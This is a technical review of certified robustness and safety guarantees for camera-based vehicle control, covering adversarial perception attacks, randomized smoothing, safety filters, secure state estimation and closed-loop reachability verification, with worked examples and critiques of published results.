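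A common Lyapunov function removes the need to wait. If a single measure of energy falls under every controller and for every stiffness in its range, no sequence of switches can make the system unstable. Snyder and colleagues also state this condition. In the example, no such function exists with a damping of 0.2, because the attacker can make the swings grow. With a damping of 2, the quantity 4e² + 2eė + ė² falls under both sets of gains, so the attacker cannot destabilise the car even by switching labels on every frame. Requiring a common function leaves the designer less freedom in choosing the gains.

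The other conditions still apply. The proof from Snyder and colleagues assumes that the unknown parameters lie in known sets, so it doesn't help a controller whose range excludes the true stiffness. The three researchers extended the method in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021), and NASA tested it on a small unmanned aircraft. In the tests, the switches came from software that periodically updated a model of the aircraft in flight. This supports the method for planned switching, but the tests didn't involve an attacker who chooses the worst moment for a switch.

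The car's speed can't change instantly. If the label changes from "sunny" to "snow" and the top speed drops from 25 to 15 metres per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared takes five seconds. During that time, the car uses the new gains and filter, which satisfy the norm condition at 15 metres per second but may not at 25. The designer can check the condition for these settings at every speed the car passes through while braking, but also has to show that the car stays stable as its speed changes.

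## What the tests on driving images found

Yang and colleagues test their method on driving images without driving a car. Each result covers only a single frame and the settings and top speed that the controller calculates for it. The tests therefore can't show what happens when the settings change from frame to frame, or whether an error grows as the car moves.

There are three sets of images:

- CARLA has 12,000 images from the driving simulator of that name, 4,000 each for sunny weather, light rain and heavy rain.
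- RTK (Road Traversing Knowledge) has 1,200 photographs of real roads, 400 each for asphalt, cobblestone and sand.
- RobotCar has 6,000 photographs of real roads, 2,000 each for sun, rain and snow.

The lookup table has rows for light and heavy rain but none for plain "rain", and Yang and colleagues don't say which range they use for RobotCar. They also don't say how they divided the images between training and testing. Neighbouring frames of a video look almost alike, so if the split was random, the clean accuracy of 94–99% would overstate how well the network does on a new road.

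### Instability under attack

The attacks use PGD. The last three columns give the instability after smoothing under the stability attack, which raises the predicted stiffness:

| Images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Instability, unprotected | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 98.6% | 0% | 200 | 6.36 | 12.50 | 25.00 |
| RTK | 94.2% | 80% | 37.5 | 18.99 | 22.50 | 29.30 |
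| RobotCar | 95.6% | 69% | 61.5 | 23.29 | 6.82 | 19.13 |

Without an attack, the unprotected classifier's instability is 0 on all three sets. Smoothing lowers the instability under attack in every case, though only by half on RTK. The best noise level σ differs between sets, and a designer has to choose it before an attack, so the best figure in each row is a little optimistic.

Yang and colleagues give no formula or unit for instability, so its values are hard to interpret. They describe it as instability in the Lyapunov sense, but a system is either Lyapunov stable or it isn't, which doesn't explain a value like 6.36. The measure may be an average over frames, with 200 points for each wrong label, which would fit the results for the attacked classifier. Accuracies of 0%, 80% and 69% would then give 200, 40 and 62, close to the reported 200, 37.5 and 61.5. If this guess is right, the best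 smoothed versions still give the controller an unsafe range on about 3%, 9% and 3% of frames.

The guess fits the clean results less well. The classifier mislabels 1.4–5.8% of clean frames, which would give 3 to 12 points unless all those mistakes were on the cautious side.

Instability above zero means that the certificates don't protect every attacked image. On some images, either the attack was larger than the certified radius or the smoothed classifier was already wrong before the attack. The results don't show which, because they include no test of the smoothed classifier on clean images. On CARLA, instability rises with σ, as one would expect if the noise itself caused many of the errors.

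### How large was the attack?

Yang and colleagues give the attack's radius as 255, without a norm or a brightness scale. The number has two plausible readings.

The 255 may be shorthand for 255/255, an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 on images with brightness from 0 to 1. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Greg Yang and colleagues, 2019) writes ℓ2 sizes this way, for example 127/255 for a radius of about 0.5. If the norm is literally 255 on that scale, the attacker could change 43% of the values in a 224 by 224 colour image from 0 to 1. If 255 is an ℓ∞ limit on ordinary pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, the attacker could replace the image with any other.

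The first reading seems more likely, because an attacker who could repaint almost half the picture would surely lower the unprotected RTK classifier's accuracy below 80%.

Under that reading, the attack exceeds the largest radius certified at σ = 0.25, about 0.6. In that case, the best CARLA and RTK results measure robustness to one attack and aren't guaranteed by a certificate. Under the literal reading, no certificate in the paper covers the attack at any noise level.

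The result also depends on how the attacker targets the smoothed classifier, and Yang and colleagues don't describe this. Salman and colleagues show that the attack has to target the vote. At each step, their attack runs the network on several noisy copies of the image, averages the probability of the true label, and changes the image to lower that average. Averaging the loss over the copies instead works badly.

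Suppose the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another. An attack that lowers the second probability to 0.000001 doubles the average loss, from 3.5 to 7.0, but the average probability stays at 0.45 because the second was already close to zero. If the tests on driving images used a weak attack of this kind, or reused perturbations computed for the unprotected network, they make smoothing look better than it is.

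### Certified radii close to the sampling limit

The table of certificates for the stability attack can't be right as printed. It gives RobotCar a radius of 2.26 at σ = 0.25, nine times the noise level, and certifying that would take about 10²⁰ noisy copies of each image. Swapping its rows and columns makes the radii grow with σ and brings them close to the certificates for the efficiency attack. In the corrected version below, the first number in each cell is the radius for staying in the safe label set, and the second is the radius for keeping the same label:

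| σ | CARLA | RTK | RobotCar | Largest possible with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.57 / 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 / 1.19 | 1.09 / 1.06 | 1.14 / 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 1.0 | 2.26 / 2.26 | 1.99 / 1.84 | 2.06 / 1.92 | 2.46 |

The instability figures are in the same table and may be transposed too. If so, the best result would be 6.82 for RTK and 19.13 for RobotCar, though the paper's text repeats the figures as printed.

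Yang and colleagues don't give the number of noisy copies, but the radii match what about 1,000 would produce. The CARLA radii are 92–99% of the largest possible with that many copies, so the votes must have been close to unanimous on most frames, and more copies would probably give larger radii. The safe label sets add at most 8% because, when one label gets nearly all the votes, it hardly matters which of the others count as unsafe.

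If these are averages over all frames, they also limit how many frames can have a small radius. On CARLA at σ = 1.0, at most 14% can have a radius below 1.0. So if the attack had a norm of 1.0, the certificates cover it on at least 86% of frames, though the certified label may be wrong on some of those. The paper doesn't report certified accuracy at a stated radius, which would show how many frames are both correctly labeled and certified to that radius.

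### Speed

The second measure, velocity, is the highest speed that the controller considers safe. The table gives it with and without the efficiency attack, and the last column is the range over the three noise levels:

| Network and images | No attack | Attack, unprotected | Attack, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, CARLA | 29.42 | 27.36 | 29.41–29.42 |
| Classifier, RTK | 28.45 | 27.83 | 28.10–28.22 |
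| Classifier, RobotCar | 28.46 | 25.35 | 27.64–28.12 |
| Regressor, CARLA | 16.82 | 16.32 | 16.65–16.79 |
| Regressor, RTK | 16.01 | 15.64 | 15.83–15.97 |
| Regressor, RobotCar | 16.03 | 15.04 | 15.89–16.00 |

In the paper's text, however, the attack cuts the average speed on CARLA from around 28 to 13. If the text is right, smoothing prevents the loss of about half the car's speed, compared with 7% if the table is right.

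The speeds in the table also depend surprisingly little on the road. Based on the midpoints of the ranges, the average stiffness is about 73,000 newtons per radian for CARLA and 46,000 for RTK, but the classifier's clean speeds differ by only 3%. If the real road barely affects the top speed, a false label can't change it much either, which is why the efficiency attack looks harmless.

### The regression results

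The regressor reuses the classifier's image-processing layers and adds a linear model that predicts the stiffness. Under attack, its typical error grows five to seven times as large, and instability rises from 0 to 200 on all three image sets. With median smoothing, instability is 0 at every noise level, and the speed stays within about 1% of what it is without an attack.

These are the best figures in the paper, but it is unclear how much the certificate contributed to them. Yang and colleagues don't report the budget ε, the model error bound β or the width of the intervals. The theorem's protection comes from widening the interval, which usually slows the car, but here the speed hardly changes. For a budget of 1.0 at σ = 0.25, each interval would need about 218,000 noisy copies. If the intervals were computed for a smaller budget, the zeros are a good experimental result, but the theorem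 doesn't guarantee them.

The regressor's car is also much slower than the classifier's, at 16.8 against 29.4 on clean CARLA images. The paper doesn't explain why. Some of the stability may come from driving slowly.

### A simulated car on a slippery road

*Robust Vehicle Lane Keeping Control with Networked Proactive Adaptation*, an earlier paper (2020), did simulate a car over time, but without a camera or an attacker. It uses the same kind of L1 controller and the same speed calculation, but estimates the stiffness from weather forecasts and reports from other vehicles. The controller set the speed to 18.61 metres per second on a rainy road with a stiffness of 51,867 and to 12.96 on a snowy road with a stiffness of 23,214, and it kept the car stable on both.

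On the snowy road, a controller designed for a dry-road stiffness of around 80,000 failed to stabilise the car. One designed for 60,000 succeeded, but with a relatively large error. This directly supports the premise of the stability attack, that a controller designed for more grip than the road provides can fail to stabilise the car.

The simulation's bicycle model, however, ignores the limit on tyre grip. The road's radius of curvature varies between 15 and 45 metres. At 12.96 metres per second, the tightest bend requires a sideways acceleration of 11 metres per second squared, which is more than gravity and more than tyres can provide on a snowy road.

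### Lane centring without a proof

*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tests a defence on a car that moves and reacts, using openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Openpilot's network finds the left and right lane lines, predicts a path, and gives each line a confidence score. A planner averages the two lines and the predicted path, and a controller steers along the resulting path.

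The attacker places a patch on the road that looks like dirt to a human driver. The patch can steer the car out of its lane within a second. On a motorway, that takes a sideways deviation of 0.735 metres. In one test the patch was 96 metres long. As the car approaches the patch, the network's confidence in the lane lines drops, so the planner relies more on the predicted path, which the patch also bends.

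The defence uses the drop in confidence as an alarm and then changes the planning and control:

1. It estimates the uncertainty of each point on the lane lines. One part comes from the network's own output. The other comes from running the network 20 times with a random fifth of its units switched off and measuring how much the answers vary.
2. It moves both lane lines inwards by one standard deviation. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the area that counts as safe narrows ahead of the car.
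3. It gives the more certain line more weight. If the left line has three times the total uncertainty of the right, it gets a quarter of the weight.
4. It mixes this path with openpilot's original one, relying more on the new path the lower the confidence is.
5. It uses the most confident result from the last seven frames, about 0.35 seconds, and brakes if the car is going too fast.

(The published pseudocode has the test in step 4 the wrong way round, so that low confidence selects the original path. The text makes the intention clear.)

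Jiao and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 20 metres per second and tried twelve combinations of patch position and the share of the patch that the attacker could alter. With the original system, the car deviated by 0.8 to 1.2 metres and left its lane every time. With the defence, it deviated by 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55% to 91%, and always stayed in its lane.

These results are a better measure of driving than an instability score, because they are in metres and include the car's reaction to each new frame. But they hold only for the patches tested. Even without an attacker, a margin of one standard deviation misses the true lane point about a third of the time if the errors are normally distributed. The whole defence also depends on the confidence dropping, and the patches were designed against the original openpilot. An attacker who knows about the alarm could look for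 a patch that bends the path while keeping the confidence high. One who only wants to cause trouble could instead lower the confidence to make the car brake.

Tests of one attack against one defence leave such questions open. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) evaluates existing defences against several types of attack on driving perception. As of 2021, Jiao and colleagues knew of no commercial driver-assistance system that accounted for uncertainty in its perception.

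## When the network estimates the vehicle's state

In the vehicle paper, the car uses its camera only to estimate the road's friction, and gets its position, heading and speed from other sensors that the attacker can't alter. Many vehicles instead use a network to estimate position or heading, and the controller steers by that estimate on every frame. A false position makes the controller steer towards the wrong place, rather than giving it the wrong settings as a false friction estimate does.

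### From estimate error to deviation

Let s be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres and ŝ the network's estimate of it. Every T seconds, the controller shifts the car sideways in proportion to the estimate:

s⁺ = s − Tkŝ.

Here s⁺ is the distance one step later and k is the steering gain. If Tk lies between 0 and 1 and the estimate is wrong by at most e, then |s⁺| is at most (1 − Tk)|s| + Tke, a weighted average of |s| and e. Over repeated steps, the bound on the deviation therefore approaches e from any starting point. With Tk = 0.1 and e = 0.5 metres, a car that starts 2 metres off-centre is at most about 1.02 metres off after 10 steps and 0.56 metres off after 30.

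A certificate gives e. If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 2 metres per unit of ℓ2 distance and the budget ε is 0.25, an attacker can shift the estimate by at most Lε = 0.5 metres. The final deviation is at most 0.5 metres if the clean estimate is exact, or 0.7 metres if the model error bound β is 0.2. The attacker can reach this limit by shifting the estimate the same way on every frame, because the car then settles where the estimate is zero.

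Other loops amplify the error. If Tk is 1.5, the car overshoots with every correction, and an attacker who reverses the error at each step can hold the deviation at 3e, or 1.5 metres. Momentum has a similar effect. Take the simplified car from the discussion of switching, with k = 1 and a damping of 0.2, and let it steer by the estimate:

s̈ = −ŝ − 0.2ṡ.

An attacker who reverses the error each time the car changes direction can cause a deviation of almost 6.4e, or 3.2 metres. With a damping of 2, a car that starts at rest in the lane centre never deviates by more than e. The ratio of the largest deviation to the largest estimate error, called G below, is an L1 norm like the one in the L1 controller's norm condition. A designer needs both G and the certificate to know whether the car stays in its lane.

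### Errors that grow away from the training data

A network trained on pictures taken near the lane centre may make larger errors further out, even without an attacker. If so, an error that pushes the car outwards makes the next error larger, because the pictures become less familiar. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), Dean, Matni and colleagues work out under what conditions this process stops. They assume that the car's motion follows a known linear model and that the car's state completely determines the camera image.

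Their error model has two numbers. R₀ is the largest error on the training images, and S is the fastest rate at which the error can grow with distance from a training state. Within a radius r of a training state,

error ≤ R₀ + S × distance.

To estimate S, they sample more states around each training state, take the steepest growth they observe and add a margin for the gaps between samples. The margin depends on how quickly the error can vary between samples, which the designer has to assume. Sampling also becomes impractical when the state has many components. With a spacing of r/20, each training state needs about 400 samples for a two-component state and 160,000 for a four-component state.

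Let D be the car's largest distance from the training states, and D₀ the distance it would reach with perfect estimates. The estimate errors add at most G times their own size, so

D ≤ D₀ + G(R₀ + SD).

If GS is below 1, this gives D ≤ (D₀ + GR₀)/(1 − GS). The guarantee holds only if the result is no larger than r, because the error model says nothing about states further away. With G = 1, S = 0.4, R₀ = 0.1, D₀ = 0.2 and r = 0.6, the car stays within 0.5 metres of the training states and the estimate error never exceeds 0.3 metres. If S were 0.7, the formula would give 1 metre, which is outside the radius, so there would be no guarantee. (The paper's printed bound on the estimate error leaves out a factor of S. The correct bound is (SD₀ + R₀)/(1 − GS).)

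The designer can lower G by choosing a different controller. Dean and colleagues use system level synthesis, which directly optimises the car's responses to disturbances and estimate errors, then derives the controller from those responses. A limit on G is then a convex constraint, which standard solvers handle efficiently. In the example, G may be at most about 1.18. But a controller that reacts less to estimate errors also follows its planned path less closely, which raises D₀.

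Bounds of this kind are often too cautious, but Dean and colleagues prove that for some systems no weaker condition on GS is enough. The one-line loop at the start of this discussion, where G = 1 and S must therefore be below 1, shows why. If S is exactly 1, the network could output "lane centre" wherever the car is, and the car would never correct its course.

The experiments used a simple model vehicle that followed a set path in the CARLA simulator, with 800 by 600 pixel dashboard images. One version estimated the vehicle's state with a small convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images, and another matched each image against a map of visual features. The robust controllers kept the vehicle near the training data over 200 runs. Standard controllers, which treat the estimate as an ordinary noisy measurement, let the vehicle drift away from it until the perception failed.

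This analysis does not cover an attacker who edits pixels, because the image then no longer depends on the state alone. A certificate can extend the analysis to this case if it limits the attacker's shift in the estimate to a on every image. The bound a is then added to R₀. In the example, D stays within the 0.6-metre radius only if a is at most 0.06 metres. For a network with L = 2, the attacker's perturbation budget can then be at most 0.03, far below the 0.25 that seemed harmless when the clean estimate was exact.

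In *VISION-SLS*, Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to vehicles with nonlinear dynamics. They use a large pretrained image network to reduce each picture to a few numbers, then fit an error bound that varies with the vehicle's state. The controller can therefore plan a path through places where the camera is more informative. In a simulated car task, it broke a constraint in 1.6% of 750 runs, compared with 6.5% for a controller that planned as if its observations were perfect. The theory guarantees that no run will break a constraint, so either an assumed bound failed or the solver stopped before it met every constraint.

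The error bound in *VISION-SLS* is a curve fitted to lie above the measured errors, except for some outliers, and it doesn't account for attacks. Leeman and colleagues mention network verifiers as a rigorous alternative, but say that the bounds verifiers produce typically make the controller too conservative or the optimisation harder.

### Perception contracts

The loop analysis combines a claim about the network with a claim about the controller. The perception contracts mentioned earlier, which give each state a set of allowed outputs, separate the two. Miao and colleagues require two properties of a contract:

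- Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the network's actual output lies in the set.
- Correctness: the controller keeps the vehicle in a chosen safe region whichever output from the set it receives.

For the one-line loop, a contract might allow any estimate within 0.5 metres of the truth, with |s| ≤ 1 as the safe region. If Tk = 0.1, a car at the edge of the region is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 metres off-centre after the next step, so the contract is correct. This part of the proof doesn't involve the network. A robustness certificate and a bound on the clean error would together establish that the network conforms to the contract, but in the earlier work that Miao and colleagues describe, researchers checked conformance only on data.

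At run time, the car acts on the riskiest state in the contract's preimage, which is a set of possible states. Miao and colleagues learn this set with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated runs on the same input give a spread of answers. They trained it on about 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Their safety theorem requires the set to always contain the true state, so the theorem doesn't apply to the system they built.

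How often correction kept the car safe in their car-following tests depended heavily on the steering controller. They tested three controllers on the same 15 combinations of road and bad weather in which uncorrected perception had led to a collision or a lane departure. Correction prevented this in 6 cases with one controller, 12 with another and all 15 with the third. All three controllers used the same learned model, so the choice of controller must have affected either how often the learned set missed the true state or how much harm those misses did.

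Acting on the riskiest state also requires that any command that is safe in that state is safe in all the other possible states. This is reasonable for braking behind another car, where the shortest possible distance is the worst case, but it can fail for steering. Suppose the car may be 1.5 metres right of centre or 1.4 metres left. The position on the right is riskier, so the controller steers left, which takes the car out of its lane if it was actually on the left.

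### Filters that override a dangerous command

A safety filter lets the ordinary controller drive and changes a command only when it could lead to an unsafe state. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter requires that

ḣ ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows any increasing function of h that is zero at the boundary.) The vehicle may approach the boundary, but ever more slowly as it gets closer.

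Suppose the car has to stay less than 1 metre right of the lane centre, and the command u is its sideways speed to the right. With h = 1 − s, the condition becomes u ≤ κ(1 − s). If κ is 2 per second and the car is at 0.8 metres, it may move right at no more than 0.4 metres per second. If the controller outputs 0.6, the filter returns 0.4, the nearest command that meets the condition.

An attack on the estimate could make the car seem farther from the boundary than it is. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adds a safety margin that grows with the largest possible estimate error e. In the example, the condition becomes u ≤ 2(1 − ŝ − e). With ŝ = 0.8 and e = 0.1, the limit drops to 0.2 metres per second, as if the car were at 0.9 metres.

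If a command's effect on h depends on the state, the margin also grows with the size of the command. Suppose that at the estimated state, each unit of command adds 0.3 to the rate at which h increases, but error in the estimate could make this figure wrong by 0.4. A stronger command then increases the margin by more than it increases h's rate, so there may be no command that meets the condition. Engineers often let the filter relax the condition, with a large penalty, so that it always returns a command, but the safety theorem doesn't cover a relaxed command. The theorem also assumes that a clean measurement determines the whole state, but a single picture doesn't show how fast a car is moving.

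The designer of a barrier filter has to find a suitable h. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes one, treating control as a game in which the controller tries to keep the vehicle safe and disturbances such as wind try to make it unsafe. Let c(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state, negative if x is already unsafe. The value function V satisfies

V(x) = min(c(x), max over commands of the min over disturbances of V(x⁺)),

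where x⁺ is the next state. V(x) is the smallest safety distance the vehicle will ever have if both sides play perfectly. For example, suppose a car is 0.2 metres from the edge, drifts towards it at 1 metre per second and can slow its drift by at most 2 metres per second squared. It needs 0.25 metres to stop drifting, so V is −0.05 although c is 0.2, and the car can no longer stay inside.

The filter keeps a command if V will be at least zero after the next step, whatever the disturbance. Otherwise it returns the command that gives the highest V under the worst disturbance. V is usually computed over a grid of states, and the size of that grid is the obstacle. With 100 grid points per component, a state with three components needs a million points and one with six needs a trillion. However, V is computed before the vehicle is in use, and looking it up while driving is fast.

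### GUARDIAN

Rober and colleagues combine this filter with the run-time sets described earlier, which they compute with CROWN bounds. GUARDIAN checks a command against every state in the set. If the command could make V negative from any of those states, the filter replaces it with the command with the best worst-case result over the set.

This can fail in the same way as acting on the riskiest state. If the set reaches both edges of the road, steering left is right for some states and wrong for others. The safety theorem therefore makes two assumptions:

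- Near the boundary of the safe region, V is smooth, and for any convex group of states there is a direction of command that never lowers V for any of them.
- Whenever the filter overrides a command, the set of possible states is small enough. Every state in it must either be safe for one more step under any command or belong to a single group near the boundary with a shared safe direction.

A designer can check the assumption about V before the vehicle is in use. The program has to check the assumption about the set's size while running, because that size depends on how sensitive the network is to the image it has just received. The vehicle needs a fallback for when this check fails.

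If both hold, the vehicle stays safe even when the set includes states that no command can keep safe. The true state was safe at the previous step, so some command keeps it safe now. The filter gives the strongest command in the shared safe direction, which is at least as good for the true state as that command. This argument needs a single command variable, such as the steering angle. With two variables, such as steering and braking, there may be no command that is at least as good as all others for every state. Rober and colleagues test one system with two inputs, but it splits into two independent systems with one input each.

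#### The taxiing aircraft

The main test uses TaxiNet, a system in which a network estimates an aircraft's position and heading from pictures of a runway. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and has to stay within 10 metres of the centreline. The pictures come from a flight simulator and are reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.021, which is about 5 of 255 brightness steps if the scale runs from 0 to 1.

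A PGD attack steered the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same starting point when GUARDIAN was used. Between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, the set of possible positions extended past the edge, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn. Rober and colleagues then simulated 100,000 trajectories consistent with the images, with random disturbances, and all of them stayed on the runway. The simulation moved any trajectory that left the set of possible states back into it, so these runs illustrate the theorem more than they test it.

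Each step took about 0.032 seconds on a desktop computer, well within the 0.1 seconds between steps, but a camera running at thirty frames a second would leave almost no time to spare. The image was also very small, at 8 by 16, or 128 values. The result therefore shows that the method works on a realistic control problem with a very small image, but it is little evidence of whether the method would work with a normal car camera.

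The bounds also show where a vehicle is most vulnerable. In another test, a network estimated a vehicle's position from its distances to four landmarks. When most of the landmarks lay along a diagonal, the measurements gave little information about movement across it, and attacks caused larger errors in parts of the course. GUARDIAN's sets grew there, and the filter kept the vehicle further from the edge. A Hamilton–Jacobi filter that treated the estimate as correct didn't keep the vehicle safe.

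#### Comparison with barrier functions

Rober and colleagues also compare GUARDIAN with three barrier methods on a system with one state, x, that must stay between −1 and 1. Errors in the sensor's measurement affect the estimate far more near the lower limit. By direct calculation from the sensor's formula, an error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.4 when x is near −1 and by about 0.02 when x is near 1.

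| Filter | State error it allows for | Measurement error up to 0.1 | Measurement error up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement-robust barrier | Varies with the measurement | Safe, more cautious than GUARDIAN | The optimisation fails |
| Robust barrier | One maximum for all states | Safe, equally cautious at both limits | Guarantees only a region larger than the safe one |
| Adaptive robust barrier | Adjusts while running | Crosses the lower limit | Guarantees only a region larger than the safe one |
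| GUARDIAN | Bounds computed for each measurement | Safe | Safe |

The robust barrier's one theoretical advantage is that it exists whenever an ordinary barrier function does, while a measurement-robust one may not. But its guarantee is for a region larger than the safe one, which is of little use if the safe region ends at the edge of the road.

In this system, GUARDIAN's guarantee holds as long as the possible states don't reach both limits at once. This is much less strict than requiring a small error, which is why GUARDIAN handles attacks that defeat the other filters. The comparison is narrow, though, because it uses one simple system chosen by GUARDIAN's developers, who acknowledge that the barrier methods weren't designed for adversarial attacks.

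### Calculating the pose from known geometry

GUARDIAN still has to assume a maximum error on clean observations. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) avoids this assumption when a camera sees an object of known shape, such as a stop sign or standard runway markings. Its method calculates a set that contains the camera's true pose (position and orientation) without relying on a network's estimate.

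A simple case shows the principle. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide appears 750/z pixels wide at a distance of z metres. If the camera sees a width between 49 and 51 pixels, the sign must be between 14.7 and 15.3 metres away. A full pose has six components, so the method needs more steps:

1. Before the vehicle is in use, it divides all possible poses into boxes. For each box, it computes every pixel that the object could cover from any pose inside.
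2. When an image arrives, it discards each box whose covered area can't contain the object in the image.
3. In the remaining boxes, it uses the positions of the object's corners to rule out more poses.

The result is the union of the remaining boxes. Dividing each of the six components into ten intervals would give a million boxes, so the advance calculation can be large, but the test that discards a box is quick. The method can also account for uncertainty in the camera's settings and the object's dimensions.

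The images are black and white and come from an event-based camera, a sensor that detects changes in brightness and is good at finding edges. The perturbation budget is the number of pixels that may have the wrong value, and the noise must not erase pixels along the object's edges. Random sensor noise may well leave those pixels intact, but an attacker could cover an edge with tape or paint. An attacker could also put up a sign 10% larger than standard. At 16.5 metres, it would look exactly like a standard sign at 15 metres, and the certified set would exclude the true distance unless the designer had allowed for signs of that size.

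### When a few sensors can report anything

So far, we have assumed that the attacker can change every measurement, but only slightly. An attacker who takes over a GPS receiver can make it report any position, so we can no longer assume a limit on the size of the change. The vehicle then needs enough uncompromised sensors to correct for the false readings.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) cites the central result in secure state estimation, by Fawzi and colleagues: the state can be recovered with q corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed. A system is observable if its measurements over time determine its state. For example, repeated position readings determine both a car's position and its speed, whereas speed readings alone can't determine its position.

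The factor of two arises because an attack can make two states give the same readings. Suppose the states' true readings differ only on sensors A and B, and the attacker controls one sensor. In the first state, the attacker makes A show its reading for the second state. In the second state, the attacker makes B show its reading for the first. All the readings are then identical in both cases, so no program can determine the true state from them, even if it was designed for this attack.

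A car that gets its position from a camera, a lidar and GPS can therefore withstand one corrupted sensor, because one position reading remains if any two drop out. Replacing the lidar with a wheel-speed sensor removes this protection, because without the camera and GPS the car would have only a speed reading.

Al-Eryani applies this to monitors that hand control to a trusted backup when a system nears an unsafe state. A monitor needs only enough information about the state to determine whether the system is safe, so it may tolerate more corrupted sensors than full state recovery can. In his example of a mobile-phone network, the full state could be recovered with one corrupted measurement channel, each cell could be monitored for outages with two, and the total load could be monitored with three. These results assume noise-free measurements. If the condition fails, the attacker can make a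 safe and an unsafe course look identical, so any monitor limited to those channels must either interrupt a safe course or miss an unsafe one.

Trusted sensors can increase the number of corrupted sensors that the system tolerates. If the trusted sensors alone determine the state, every other sensor can be corrupt. In the phone network, three counters that the attacker couldn't influence raised the number of tolerable corrupted channels from two to six.

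A car needs defences against both kinds of attack, and it can combine them. Suppose the certified intervals for the car's distance right of centre are 0.2–1.0 metres from the camera and 0.5–0.7 metres from lidar, while GPS gives 3–5 metres. If at most one of the three sensors is corrupt, the true position lies in at least two of the intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.7 metres. A filter such as GUARDIAN could use this range directly. But the count of corrupted sensors must include every sensor that the same attack can fool. A single patch on the road may cause errors in three cameras that run the same network, leaving the car without a majority of correct readings even though nobody has broken into any of the cameras.

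## Bounding every trajectory of the closed loop

A run-time filter corrects commands while the vehicle is moving. A designer can also look for unsafe behaviour before the vehicle is used, by computing its reachable set. This set contains all the states the vehicle could be in at each moment, from any possible starting state. If it never includes an unsafe state, no trajectory does either. For most networks nobody can compute the set exactly, so verification tools compute a larger set that contains it.

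### Pushing a set of states forward

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible starting state.
2. Bound the network's command over all the states in the set.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach next, given those states and commands.
4. Return to step 2 with the new set.

Suppose a car is between 0.8 and 1.2 metres right of the lane centre, and at each step a network steers it halfway back to the centre. If s is the car's position and u = −0.5s is the network's command, the next position is s⁺ = s + u. If the tool bounds the command with an interval, u lies between −0.6 and −0.4. Adding the two intervals gives a next position between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, although the true range is 0.4 to 0.6. A next position of 0.2 would require the car to be at 0.8 metres while the network gives the command for 1.2.

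Linear relaxation avoids most of this error because it bounds the command with lines that depend on s. Suppose the lines are −0.5s − 0.02 and −0.5s + 0.02. Substituting them into the equation puts the next position within 0.02 of 0.5s. The table compares the two methods, with all positions in metres:

| Step | True range | Command bounded by an interval | Command bounded by lines |
|---|---|---|---|
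| 0 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.20 to 0.30 | −0.20 to 0.70 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.10 to 0.15 | −0.55 to 0.80 | 0.065 to 0.185 |

After three steps, the interval method gives a range 27 times too wide, and the range is still growing while the car converges on the lane centre. With the lines, the range never extends more than 0.04 metres too far on either side.

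The same calculation can include an attack on the sensors. If the network receives s + e, where e is at most 0.1 metres in either direction, the next position lies within 0.07 metres of 0.5s. The computed range then shrinks towards ±0.14 metres. The tool allows a new error at every step, so the result covers an attacker who changes the perturbation on every frame.

With two or more state components, the shape of the set also matters. Suppose a tool stores every set as an upright box, and the vehicle's dynamics rotate the set by 45° at each step. The smallest upright square that contains a square rotated by 45° is √2 times as wide. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect, and the best tools reduce it by using shapes that can tilt and bend.

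### Cruise control and other benchmarks

The annual friendly competition ARCH-COMP compares tools for verifying closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools handled 12 benchmarks with neural-network controllers, all on the same server. One tool, CORA, represents sets with polynomials in a few bounded variables. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which are polynomials in the starting state plus a small error interval. CROWN-Reach combines these with CROWN's linear bounds on the controller's command, so it keeps track of how the command depends on the state.

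The benchmark closest to ordinary driving is adaptive cruise control. A car follows another on a straight road, and each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a. The acceleration follows the commanded value a_c with a short lag:

ȧ = −2a + 2a_c − 0.0001v².

The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Ten times a second it receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the following car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed, and it returns a_c. At the start, the following car is 79 to 100 metres behind and travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, while the lead car travels at 32 to 32.2. The lead car then brakes with a command of −2 metres per second squared. The tools must prove that for five seconds the distance between the cars stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed.

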